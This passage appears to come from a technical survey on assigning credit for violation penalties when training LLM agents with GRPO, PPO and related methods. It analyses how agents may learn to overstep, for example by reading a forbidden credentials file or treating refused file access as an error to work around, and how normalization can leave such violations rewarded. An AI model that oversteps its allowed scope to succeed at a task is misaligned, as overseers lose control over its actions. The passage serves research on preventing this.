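The same decay can keep the value function from learning about the penalty. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. With a decay of 0.95 in the value function's training targets, almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens. They set κ to 1 for the value function, so that it learns to predict the actual final score, and kept 0.95 for the policy. They also trained the value function on a fixed model's answers before reinforcement learning began. The score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and their ablations indicate that both changes were necessary. *VAPO* (2025) also sets κ to 1 for the value function and, according to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), adjusts the policy's decay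 to the length of the answer.

The remedy may not work as well for a violation penalty. Correct answers are frequent and earn a reward of 1, while a violation may occur in one episode out of a hundred and carry a penalty of 0.2, so the value function has much less to learn from. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used in the policy update without adding bias. This is true when the policy's κ is 1, because V is then only a baseline, but not when κ is 0.95. In the example, with a value function that hasn't learned to predict the penalty, the violating call gets −0.048 instead of −0.2.

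### What episode-level training has taught agents

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the outcomes of whole episodes, then compared its individual actions with the original model's. They used two tasks in which the quality of a single action can be measured: FrozenLake, a grid game where the exact value of each move can be computed, and a multi-turn programming task where unit tests can score the code after each step. They sampled 16 actions from each model in each of many identical situations.

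The trained model chose better on only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The gains came from recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the trained model chose better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. From such situations, it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

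Another experiment in the same paper shows that uniform credit alone cannot explain the decline in the quality of single steps. The researchers kept the episode-level reward, which spreads credit uniformly, and varied the number of turns allowed during training from a tenth of the maximum up to all of it. The quality of single steps held steady or rose slightly. An early mistake does less harm under a generous turn limit than under a tight one, because the agent has time to repair it. Methods with finer credit gave mixed results. With a quarter of the turns available, PPO and Group-in-Group Policy Optimization both solved about 38% of the FrozenLake problems, against 28.7% for GRPO, but on the programming task all three solved about 29%.

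This is mildly encouraging for an episode-level violation penalty. If the designer sums the penalties, nothing the agent does after call 12 can undo the violation, so it still lowers the episode's reward, unlike an early coding mistake that the agent later fixes. But Zhu and colleagues measured task progress, not violations, and the skill that grew most in their agents was working around errors. An agent that is good at this may treat a refused file access as one more error to work around.

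Training on whole episodes can also collapse. Wang and colleagues trained small models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters, for up to five turns per episode. In a gambling task and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, both GRPO and PPO improved at first and then collapsed, and the models' reasoning shrank to repeated phrases. PPO lasted longer in these two tasks, but GRPO was steadier in FrozenLake, where random slips make the value of a position hard to predict. On a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter model improved under both methods without collapsing. Because these episodes were much shorter than 40 turns, the runs show that agent training can be unstable but give little evidence of how common this is at realistic lengths.

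Their remedy could keep the model from learning from a penalty. They rank prompts by how much the rewards vary within a group and by default train only on the top quarter, which delayed or prevented collapse. In the repair task, a group of eight successes, one of them penalized for reading the credentials file, has a reward standard deviation of only 0.066, compared with 0.5 for an even mix of successes and failures. Their filter, like DAPO's, would therefore tend to discard that group.

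### When the whole episode is the right unit

Despite the noise, there is a good case for applying some penalties at the end of the episode. Li and colleagues note that outcome-only training needs just a task and a reliable check of the result, and an end-of-episode penalty likewise needs only a reliable check of whether a violation happened. A program can compare the file system before and after the episode, or search the complete log for the contents of the credentials file. Penalizing call 12 also requires establishing that the violation happened there, and a mistake would penalize the wrong call.

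Zhang gives a small proof that the log is sometimes not enough to assign credit based on a call's effect. Suppose that a condition absent from the log always determines which of two calls the agent makes, and that every episode succeeds. The log is then equally consistent with the first call raising the chance of success by 0.5 compared with the second and with the first call lowering it by 0.5. Deciding between these possibilities requires restoring the environment to its earlier state and trying the other call. This problem affects harm that the designer can recognize only by its consequences, but not violations defined by a rule, since reading a forbidden file is a violation whatever its effects.

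Other harm results from several calls together. The agent might make 30 requests to a shared build server over the episode when the task allows only 20. Or it might read a permitted file of customer names at call 8 and upload a permitted log at call 31, with the names now in the log. A check on the whole episode can find this leak, which a check on either call alone would miss. The noise argument is also weaker here, at least for the build server. If 30 of the 40 calls contribute to the excess, the decision density is 0.75 instead of 0.025, and Pernot and Retault's analysis gives little reason to use a value function.

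## Charging the penalty to the violating call

With a rule such as "stay inside this directory", the designer can tell that call 12 is a violation as soon as the agent makes it. The designer can then assign the penalty to that call and use an advantage estimator that estimates each call's advantage separately. These estimators differ in which other calls share the penalty and in what they compare the violating call with. Moving the penalty to call 12 affects that call less than one might expect.

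### The advantage of call 12

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two succeed cleanly, two succeed after reading the credentials file at call 12, and four fail cleanly. For simplicity, let each advantage be the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by σ. If the penalty applies to the whole episode, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 respectively, and their mean across the group is 0.45. Every token of a violating attempt then gets an advantage of 0.8 − 0.45 = +0.35.

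Now charge only call 12. Half of the attempts succeed, so a success earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the task. Two of the eight attempts incur the penalty, so the mean penalty term is −0.05, and call 12 gets −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15 for the violation. Its total advantage is

$$0.5 - 0.15 = +0.35,$$

exactly what it was before. Subtracting a mean is a linear operation, so it makes no difference whether the designer subtracts it from the total or from each part.

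Moving the penalty therefore can't stop a violation that pays. Here all the violating attempts succeeded and only a third of the clean ones did, so call 12's advantage turns negative only if p exceeds the difference, 2/3. That threshold is the same wherever the designer charges the penalty. (Eight attempts are far too few to show that reading the file caused the successes.)

What does change is the advantage of the other calls in a violating attempt:

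| Calls charged | Calls 1–11 | Call 12 | Calls 13–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Call 12 only | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Calls 1 to 12 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.50 |

### One call, or all the calls up to it

*MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model for autonomous driving, assigns penalties the most narrowly. It normalizes each turn's reward against the rewards for the same turn in the other attempts, and applies it only to that turn's tokens. In the repair task, this would apply the penalty only to call 12.

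Charging only the violating call leaves preparatory calls unpenalized. Suppose that call 5 searches for files with "password" in their names, that the model reads the credentials in half of the episodes that contain this search and in no others, and that reading them raises the chance of success by 0.1. The search then adds 0.05 to the expected task reward and 0.1 to the expected penalty. Charging calls 1 to 12 gives the search a net effect of −0.05, so training discourages it. Charging only call 12 leaves the search with its gain of 0.05, so training encourages it. Reading the file at call 12 has a net loss of 0.1 either way, so the model should gradually stop doing it, and the search will then lose its benefit too. Until then, training increasingly leads the model into the situation where it violates.

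Charging the penalty to calls 1 to 12 is correct on average, since later calls cannot affect it. But it also penalizes up to eleven calls that did not contribute to the violation. Under the earlier approximations for the noise of episode-level credit, charging twelve calls gives 12 times the variance of charging one, compared with 40 times for charging the whole episode. If the violation happens at call 40, the variance is no lower than when the whole episode is charged.

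One compromise is to discount the penalty as it is carried back to earlier calls. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images by writing code, assigns −0.5 to each turn whose code fails to run and carries it back to earlier turns with a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9 per call, a penalty of 0.2 at call 12 would count as 0.096 at call 5 and 0.063 at call 1. The search for passwords would still receive part of the penalty, and the opening calls would receive less.

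Charging only the violating call has one advantage. Suppose all eight attempts succeed and each reads the file once, but at a different call. Every episode scores 0.8, so episode-level charging provides no learning signal. A comparison at each call position gives every violating call −0.2 + 0.025 = −0.175, because the other seven attempts were clean at that position. Using the whole return would not discourage these violations, since a model that declines to read the file at call 12 but reads it at call 15 gets no higher return. The narrow charge does not account for later consequences, which is useful here because it discourages each violation even when another would have followed.

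### Adding up normalized rewards from later steps

GRPO has had a step-level form from the start. The process-supervision version in *DeepSeekMath* uses a trained reward model to score every reasoning step, pools the scores of all steps in all the group's answers, and normalizes them with the pool's mean and standard deviation. Each token then gets the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it:

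$$\tilde r_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_{steps}}{\sigma_{steps}}, \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge k(t)} \tilde r_{i,k},$$

where $k(t)$ is the step that contains token t.

For the violation penalty, the example group has 320 step scores, of which two are −0.2 and the rest zero, so the mean is −0.00125. Dividing by σ has a drastic effect on a rare penalty, so that step is left out here. Subtracting the mean gives −0.19875 for each violating step and +0.00125 for each clean one. Summing these scores from each call to the end of the violating attempt gives −0.15 at call 1, −0.164 at call 12 and +0.035 at call 13.

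This formula applies the penalty to calls 1 to 12, as intended, but it also adds a small positive amount for every clean step, so longer episodes receive more. Another 40 clean calls that accomplish nothing would add 0.05, a quarter of the penalty. The baseline proof doesn't cover this case, because the number of baselines the formula subtracts depends on how long the model continues.

MT-GRPO, the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps the outcome and the intermediate rewards apart. The outcome advantage $A^O_i$ compares final rewards across the group, as GRPO does. For the intermediate advantage $A^I_{i,l}$, the method samples G alternative actions from the same situation at turn l and normalizes their immediate rewards. In an episode of K turns, every token of turn k gets

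$$\hat A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k} A^O_i,$$

where α, between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later.

Sampling alternatives at every turn makes the episodes branch, and Wei and colleagues calculate that the method needs $G^{K-1}$ episodes for G alternatives per turn and K turns. That is G episodes for two turns, but $8^{39}$, or about $10^{35}$, for eight alternatives over 40 calls. The method also requires every episode in a group to have the same number of turns. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives a version without branching, which compares the reward at turn l with the other attempts' rewards at turn l and sets α to 1. This version needs no more episodes than GRPO, but the calls it compares may come from different situations.

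The discount can change the sign of call 12's advantage. With α at 0.95, the task part at call 12 shrinks to $0.95^{28} \times 0.5$, about 0.119, while the penalty part stays at −0.15, so the total is −0.031 instead of +0.35. This change comes from the discount, not from the placement of the penalty. The discount reduces the task reward at call 12 to a quarter of its size, which has the same effect on the sign as multiplying p by about four. For a violation at call 38, the equivalent increase in p is only about 11%, so the same coefficient deters early violations much more strongly than late ones.

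### Withholding credit for later success

Zhou, Yue and colleagues built *ToolVerse*, a collection of about 4,400 tools in 422 simulated environments, and an estimator with a local and a future part. Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, give a turn a reward $r_{i,t}$ of 1 if it includes all the tool calls in a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The local advantage normalizes this reward against the same turn in the other attempts. The future part first computes

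$$F_{i,t} = r_{i,t} \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{i,t+k+1}$$

and normalizes it in the same way. The total is the local advantage plus, by default, half the future advantage. The leading factor $r_{i,t}$ works as a gate, so a wrong turn gets no credit for anything that goes right afterwards.

A designer could use the same gate for violations by setting it to zero at a violating call. In the repair task, where the only later reward is for success, the clean successes then have a future value of 1 at call 12 and the six other attempts have 0. The mean is 0.25, so this part gives the violating call −0.25 (before weighting) instead of +0.5. This does change whether the violation is advantageous, because the call loses its credit for the whole task reward instead of losing 0.2.

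The gate has the same effect on call 12 as ending the episode there, except that the agent can continue and learn from what follows. The gate still needs to be combined with a local penalty for violations in attempts that fail anyway. Because the gates on calls 1 to 11 are open, the search for passwords keeps its full credit for the success.

### Comparing calls made from the same state

Feng and colleagues obtain same-state comparisons without branching. Their method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), treats the calls made from a recurring environment state as a step-level group. If $R_{i,t}$ is the discounted return from call t onwards, the advantage is

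$$\hat A_{i,t} = A^E_i + \omega\, \frac{R_{i,t} - \text{mean of } R \text{ in the step-level group}}{F},$$

where $A^E_i$ is the usual episode-level advantage and F is either the standard deviation or 1. The experiments set ω to 1.

If the repository is the same before call 12 in all eight attempts in the example, and F is 1 with no discounting, each part contributes +0.35 to the violating call. The penalty still reaches the other 39 calls through $A^E_i$. To prevent this, the designer has to leave the penalty out of the episode-level part and include it only in the returns.

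The position-based methods don't need states to recur, but they compare calls that may have little in common. Suppose that by call 12 half the attempts have found the bug and have a 0.9 chance of success, while the others have a 0.1 chance, and that reading the credentials doesn't improve either chance. The average task reward is 0.5. A violating call then gets 0.4 − 0.15 = +0.25 on average in a promising attempt and −0.55 in a poor one, so the same violation appears good or bad depending on the attempt it occurs in.

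In both cases, a clean call from the same situation would get 0.2 more. As with episode-level credit, the mismatch therefore averages out if the model samples both choices often enough. But a given situation in a 40-call episode may never recur. If the model violates in a promising situation, the update encourages the violation, and there may be no clean call from that situation to correct it.

Exact matching of environment states does not fully solve this. Reading a file leaves the repository unchanged, so an attempt that has seen the credentials can land in the same step-level group as attempts that have not. If the agent then uses the credentials successfully at call 20, the comparison credits call 20 with an advantage the agent gained by reading them at call 12. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states when exact matches are rare, which would allow more comparisons but make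 groups that mix the two kinds of attempt more likely.

Zhang describes when a comparison isolates the effect of a call. The training software must restore the same effective state before each alternative, and the continuations must use the same model, horizon, scoring and sources of chance. The average difference in return is then an unbiased estimate of what the choice contributed. Feeding the same text back to the model is not enough, because that doesn't restore the environment.

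Fully restoring the sandbox at every call takes a lot of computation, but a designer could do it only for violations. Rerunning each of the two violating attempts once from call 12, with a clean call replacing the violating one, would take 58 extra calls, or 18% of the group's 320. However, one rerun per violation gives a very noisy estimate, and restoring a sandbox doesn't undo a request that has already reached an outside server.

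### Credit from changes in a predicted outcome

A value function can replace the comparison with other attempts. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, propose CARL, which divides each episode at the points where the agent uses a tool. One segment writes the tool call, the next extracts what matters from the reply, and a last one gives the answer, so an episode with K tool calls has 2K + 1 segments. A value function V predicts the chance of a correct answer at every boundary. A segment's advantage is the change in that prediction,

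$$A(\text{segment } k) = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k),$$

and the last segment gets the actual reward minus the last prediction. The advantages of all the segments add up to $R - V(s_0)$, the final reward minus the prediction at the start. This is PPO's generalized advantage estimation with a decay of zero, at the level of segments.

CARL has no violation penalty, but it is simple to subtract one from the violating call's credit. If reading the credentials raises the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, call 12 gets +0.2 for the task and −0.2 for the violation, a total of zero. If the credentials are useless, it gets −0.2 whether or not the attempt later succeeds. Under GRPO, the same useless call gets +0.35 in the example group because its attempt succeeded for other reasons. The value function removes most of that luck, but it doesn't remove a real gain. If the credentials raise the chance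 of success by 0.3, call 12 gets a total of +0.1, and training reinforces the violation more efficiently than it would with episode-level credit.

*TRACE* uses a frozen copy of the starting model, instead of a trained value function, to measure how predictable the correct answer has become after each tool reply. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. The value is $\log(d_0/d_k)$, so a call that halves $d$ receives a credit of log 2, about 0.69, before weighting. The method requires a short answer known in advance, which suits search questions but not code repairs. It could also give a search agent its largest credit of the episode for opening a forbidden page that contains the answer.

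Because a search may prove useful only when the agent opens one of its results, *TRACE* averages each change with those of the next two calls, with each weight 0.8 times the one before. If a designer spread a penalty of 0.2 at call 12 in the same way, call 12 would get −0.082, call 11 −0.066 and call 10 −0.052. The calls that immediately prepared for the violation would share the penalty, but the search at call 5 would get none of it.

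### A separate value function for violations

The designer can also train a value function to predict violations. Let $c_t$ be 1 if call t violates and 0 otherwise, and let $V_c(s)$ be the expected number of violations still to come. Then

$$A^{c}_t = c_t + V_c(s_{t+1}) - V_c(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = A^{task}_t - p\,A^{c}_t.$$

In the example, a quarter of the attempts violate at call 12 and nowhere else, so $V_c$ is 0.25 just before that call. A violating call has a cost advantage of 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.75, which contributes −0.15 when multiplied by p. A clean call contributes +0.05. These numbers match those from the group comparison, but this calculation doesn't require the other attempts to be in the same situation.

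Suppose that the search for passwords at call 5 raises the expected number of violations from 0.25 to 0.5. Call 5 immediately gets −0.05, even if no violation follows, and a violation at call 12 then gets −0.10. Calls that leave the risk unchanged get no penalty. An accurate cost value function therefore avoids both errors described above, which were failing to penalize preparation and penalizing calls that did not contribute to the violation.

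Predicting the penalties accurately is difficult. If one episode in a hundred contains a violation with a penalty of 0.2, a function that always predicts no penalty has a mean squared error of only 0.0004 at the start of an episode. A prediction of 0.5 for a task reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an error of 0.25. The task reward would therefore dominate the training error of a single value function for the total reward, which is one reason to use separate functions for the task reward and the penalties. Another is that the designer may change p during training. A function that predicts the number of violations needs no retraining merely because p has changed, though it must still be updated as the model's behaviour changes.

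If $V_c$ has learned nothing and always predicts zero, the formula assigns the full 0.2 penalty to call 12 and none to any other call, which is tolerable. By contrast, if the designer enters the penalty at the end of the episode, an untrained value function leaves most of the penalty near call 40. A value function that has learned something false is more harmful. For example, one that associates long directory listings with violations will discourage the agent from listing directories.

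### Experimental results

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and on the simulated shopping site WebShop. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, sampled eight episodes per group and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows success rates, and its GiGPO results are for the version that divides by the standard deviation.

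| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.8% |

Removing either the episode-level or the step-level part lowered success substantially. The extra computation took about half a second in an iteration of about six minutes.

These gains depend on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step-level groups contained at least two calls, partly because untrained agents go in loops. If no state recurs, the step-level part is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In the *TRACE* experiments, which used search tasks with up to 60 tool calls, GiGPO scored below GRPO on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, with 27.7 against 30.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 33.0 against 36.4 for a 30-billion-parameter model. A lack of matching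 states would explain equal scores but not lower ones, so the step-level comparisons may have done some harm there.

*TRACE* scored 35.6 with the smaller model and 42.6 with the larger on the same benchmark. Averaged over four search benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 4.5 and 5.6 points, respectively. With the smaller model, moderate window lengths gave scores of 34.7 and 35.6, while the longest gave 28.9, below GRPO. The ablations are single training runs, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop at the longest window is fairly large.

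Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with Search-R1, an existing method for training search agents, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. CARL's average exact-match score was 6.7 points above the PPO version of Search-R1 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 9.6 points above the GRPO version with a 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison with PPO is fairly well controlled, because both methods pretrained their value functions in the same way. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, CARL used tools 53% less often than the PPO version, even though it didn't penalize unnecessary calls. Without value-function pretraining, CARL's score on the benchmark HotpotQA fell by about 9 points. The benchmark questions required only a few tool calls each, whereas CARL would divide a 40-call episode into 81 segments.

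All of these experiments measured task success or answer accuracy, not violations. They show that finer credit can help a model learn which calls are useful, and it is reasonable to expect some of the same benefit for penalties. But violations in a real training run may be much rarer than useful calls are in these experiments.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers some evidence on innocent calls. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with tools, using an episode-level credit method that it calls MT-GRPO, though this isn't Wei and colleagues' method. Accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a model without tools, and a growing share of tool calls failed to run. Failed attempts contained more tool tokens per turn than successful ones, partly because the model tends to retry after an error, so the advantages on tool tokens summed to less than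 zero in most batches. The paper concludes that training was suppressing tool use. A negative sum doesn't prove this, because the effect of training depends on how a tool call compares with the alternatives at the same point. Still, mean accuracy rose by 3.6 points with a method that shifts the average advantage of tool tokens up to zero whenever it is negative and makes two other corrections. The shift preserves differences between attempts, so a penalty on one attempt's call would still count against that call relative to the others.

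The closest experiments to a violation penalty penalise code that fails to run. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained mathematics models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one variant they subtracted 0.5 from any response containing code that would not run. If the rewards are rescaled to 0 and 1, this penalty becomes 0.25, close to the 0.2 in the running example. It did not improve accuracy. They suspect that it pushed the model towards overly simple code that was less likely to fail but also less useful, though they did not test this.

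*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that a reward for working code with a weight of 0.1 raised peak accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1% in one setup and from 38.3% to 41.0% in another, but a weight of 0.5 reduced performance. Neither experiment compared charging the failed call with charging the whole response, so they don't settle where a penalty should go. Failed code also differs from a violation. A model that attempts ambitious code will sometimes write code that crashes, and penalizing the crash discourages such attempts. But a model can learn to repair a test without reading a forbidden credentials file, so a penalty confined to that call should interfere less with useful exploration.

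## How group normalization changes the weight of a penalty

The examples of call-level penalties left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. With this division, a penalty of 0.2 can count five times as much in one group as in another, and in some groups the coefficient p does not affect the update.

### The effective weight

Let $R_i$ be the task reward of episode i and $C_i$ the number of violations charged to it, so that its total reward is $r_i = R_i - pC_i$. GRPO's advantage then splits into a task part and a penalty part:

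$$\hat A_i = \frac{(R_i - \mu_R) - p\,(C_i - \mu_C)}{\sigma_{total}} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_{total}}\, z^R_i - \frac{p\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_{total}}\, z^C_i,$$

where $z^R_i$ and $z^C_i$ are the episode's task reward and violation count, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. The penalty's effective weight is $p\sigma_C/\sigma_{total}$. It depends on p, but also on how much the violations and the total rewards vary within the group:

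$$\sigma_{total}^2 = \sigma_R^2 + p^2\sigma_C^2 - 2p\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C).$$

The division applies to both parts equally, so within one group a violation still costs exactly p times what a success earns. Nor can dividing by a positive number change the sign of an advantage. What the division changes is the size of the lesson. Two attempts with the same task result, one of them with one more violation, differ in advantage by

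$$\frac{p}{\sigma_{total}},$$

and this gap can vary enormously between groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squares of a group's advantages add up to G, the number of attempts in the group, unless all its rewards are equal. In the version of GRPO that Mishra and colleagues analyse, which only subtracts the mean, the update shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike. With the division, eight attempts that differ only by a penalty of 0.2 change the model about as much as eight attempts split between success and failure.

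### Five groups with the same penalty

The table shows the advantages in groups of eight attempts at the repair task, with p at 0.2 and at most one violation per attempt.

| Group | Clean success | Violating success | Clean failure | Violating failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean successes, 2 violating successes, 4 clean failures | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 | |
| 8 successes, 2 of them violating | +0.58 | −1.73 | | |
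| 8 failures, 2 of them violating | | | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 successes and 4 failures, all violating | | +1.00 | | −1.00 |
| 1 violating success, 7 clean failures | | +2.65 | −0.38 | |

In the top row, where results are mixed, $\sigma_{total}$ is 0.456 and the penalty's effective weight is 0.19. The advantage of a clean success is 0.44 higher than that of a violating one. Both advantages are positive, so the update makes violating successes more likely, though less so than clean ones.

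**Everyone succeeds.** Here the task rewards don't vary, so $\sigma_{total} = p\sigma_C$ and p cancels:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{-p\,(C_i - \mu_C)}{p\,\sigma_C} = -\frac{C_i - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}.$$

The effective weight is 1 whether the designer sets p to 0.002 or to 200. The gap grows to 2.31, more than five times the gap in the mixed group. (Training software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so p starts to matter again only when $p\sigma_C$ is about as small as that constant.)

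A single failure is enough to undo this. If one of the six clean attempts fails, it gets −2.55 and the two violating successes get only −0.08 each. The violating attempts are the same in both groups, but the training signal against them almost disappears because another attempt failed.

When all eight attempts in a group fail and two of them incur the violation penalty, the advantages are the same as when all eight succeed. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the two violating failures get −1.73 each, the six clean failures get +0.58 each. Without the penalty, this group would have had no effect on the model, but now the update reinforces every token of each clean failure, even one in which the agent gave up after three calls.

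When every rollout in the group violates, the penalty lowers each reward and the group mean by 0.2, so it cancels out. The four successful rollouts still get an advantage of +1, and the update makes their violations more likely, just as it would with no penalty.

**Only the violation succeeds.** The bottom row is the most worrying case. The violating attempt scores 1 − p and the others score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation both contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels in the normalized advantage. The violating attempt gets +2.65 for any p below 1. On a task that the model can solve only by overstepping, a penalty of 0.2 or even 0.9 therefore has no effect in such a group. If p is slightly above 1, the advantage flips to −2.65. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would let the penalty lower the advantage gradually, from 0.875 without a penalty to 0.7 at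 a penalty of 0.2.

### One attempt with many violations

Suppose all eight attempts succeed and each violation carries a penalty of 0.2. One attempt commits ten violations, another commits one, and the other six commit none. The mean is 1.375 violations, so the attempt with one violation is better than average. The advantages are −2.63, +0.11 and +0.42 respectively, so the update reinforces the single violation.

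The mean determines the sign here, but the standard deviation also weakens the penalty for a single violation. Without the ten violations, the attempt with one violation would have been the only one penalized and would have received −2.65, against +0.38 for the clean attempts, a gap of 3.02. The outlier makes $\sigma_C$ about ten times as large, which reduces the gap to 0.31.

The capped sum described earlier helps because, if the penalty stops growing at 0.6, the attempt with ten violations is penalized as if it had three. The advantages become −2.5 for that attempt, +0.5 for the clean ones and −0.5 for the attempt with one violation, which is now negative as the designer intended.

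### A lone violator and a very large penalty

If the task rewards are equal and a share v of the attempts violates once, the advantages depend only on v:

$$\hat A_{violating} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad \hat A_{clean} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

When only one attempt in a group commits a violation, v = 1/G and that attempt's advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, the most negative value possible in a group of that size. This advantage is −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, the magnitude is slightly smaller. The advantage is then $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or −2.47 for eight attempts.

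Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, derived the same formulas for right and wrong answers and observed their effects while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. As accuracy rose, correct answers got advantages close to zero and the remaining errors got increasingly negative ones. This is useful for penalizing violations, because as a violation becomes rarer, each remaining instance gets a more negative advantage if the attempts in its group have equal task rewards.

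The extreme can be much larger when the software normalizes calls instead of episodes. The process-supervision version of GRPO pools the scores of all steps in a group. In the earlier example, the pool for the violation penalty held 320 calls, two of them with a score of −0.2. That example left out division by the standard deviation. Including it turns each −0.2 into −12.6 and gives each clean call +0.08.

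A very large p creates a different problem by weakening the task signal. Normalization fixes the overall size of the group's advantages, so a larger penalty can discourage violations more only by reducing the effect of the task reward. As p grows, $\sigma_{total}$ approaches $p\sigma_C$, so the penalty's effective weight approaches 1 and the task reward's approaches zero. In the mixed group, with p at 10, the clean successes get +0.74, the clean failures +0.49 and the violating successes −1.72. The gap between clean successes and clean failures has shrunk from 2.20 to 0.25. The clean failures get a positive advantage as soon as p exceeds 2.

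### Why penalties are weakest at intermediate difficulty

The proportion of groups with equal task scores depends on how hard the prompt is. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of success, all eight succeed in 66% of groups. With a 5% chance, all eight fail in 66% of groups. With a 50% chance, fewer than 1% of groups have equal scores. The same violation is therefore penalized most strongly on very easy and very hard prompts.

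Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, derived this for a penalty on long answers. They wanted a model to answer easy mathematics problems briefly and to keep reasoning at length about hard ones, so they made the penalty's coefficient depend on the share of correct answers in the group. Treating the penalty and correctness as independent, they found that the advantage multiplies each unit of penalty by

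$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{s(1-s) + p^2\sigma_C^2}},$$

written here in the notation for violations, with s as the share of successes. The term s(1 − s) is the variance of a success-or-failure reward. It is largest at s = 0.5, where the penalty therefore counts least. Near 0 and 1 the term vanishes, p cancels and the factor becomes $1/\sigma_C$. With p at 0.2 and a quarter of the attempts violating, the factor is 0.39 when half the attempts succeed, 0.59 when seven in eight do, and 2.31 when all do. Most of the increase comes at the very end, when the last failure disappears.

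Independence is a reasonable approximation for some penalties, but not when the violation affects success. In the mixed group above, both violating attempts succeeded, so the penalty brought the successes closer to the failures and reduced $\sigma_{total}$, giving a gap of 0.44. If the two violations had been among the four failures, the penalty would have spread the rewards further apart and the gap would have been 0.36. The approximation fails completely when only the violating attempt succeeds, because violation and success then coincide.

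This pattern is bad for violation penalties because the penalty has the least weight on prompts of intermediate difficulty, where a forbidden shortcut can easily turn a failure into a success. It has the most weight on easy prompts, where the shortcut gains little. A model could learn to stay within scope when it hardly needs the shortcut but keep overstepping where the shortcut helps it succeed.

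Chen and colleagues compared the usual method with one that normalizes the task reward and the penalty separately before combining them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with eight answers per problem. Separate normalization gave higher accuracy at a given answer length for every coefficient they plotted, so the benefit probably did not come only from happening to get a better overall weight. Their full method reduced the average answer from 10,280 tokens to 6,097, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 50.2%. Without separate normalization, the full method performed so badly that they left it out of the comparison plot.

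A length penalty has some effect in nearly every group, because answers almost always differ in length. But if 1% of attempts contain a violation, a violation penalty affects only about 8% of groups of eight. Nearly all of those groups contain only one violating attempt, so what the model learns about violations depends heavily on how the other seven attempts happened to turn out.

### Positive advantages for failed attempts

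Without a penalty, every failed repair scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so no failure can score above its group's mean. With a penalty, repairs that commit violations can score below 0, so a failed repair without a violation can score above the mean.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that judges pairs of candidate solutions. The rewards had four levels, 1 and 0.5 for correct judgments and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. In one group with a mean reward of −1.125, a wrong judgment with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues argue that a failure should never get a positive advantage, so they keep the baseline from falling below the reward that separates wrong from correct answers.

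Their principle goes further than policy-gradient theory requires. A clean failure should become more likely relative to a violating failure, and an ordinary way to achieve that is to give the clean failure a positive advantage and the violating one a negative advantage. A baseline independent of the attempt doesn't change the average update. The experimental evidence against positive advantages is also modest. A model trained with the raised baseline to judge code averaged 61.7% on mathematics, which it hadn't trained on, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. On code it scored 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for GRPO.

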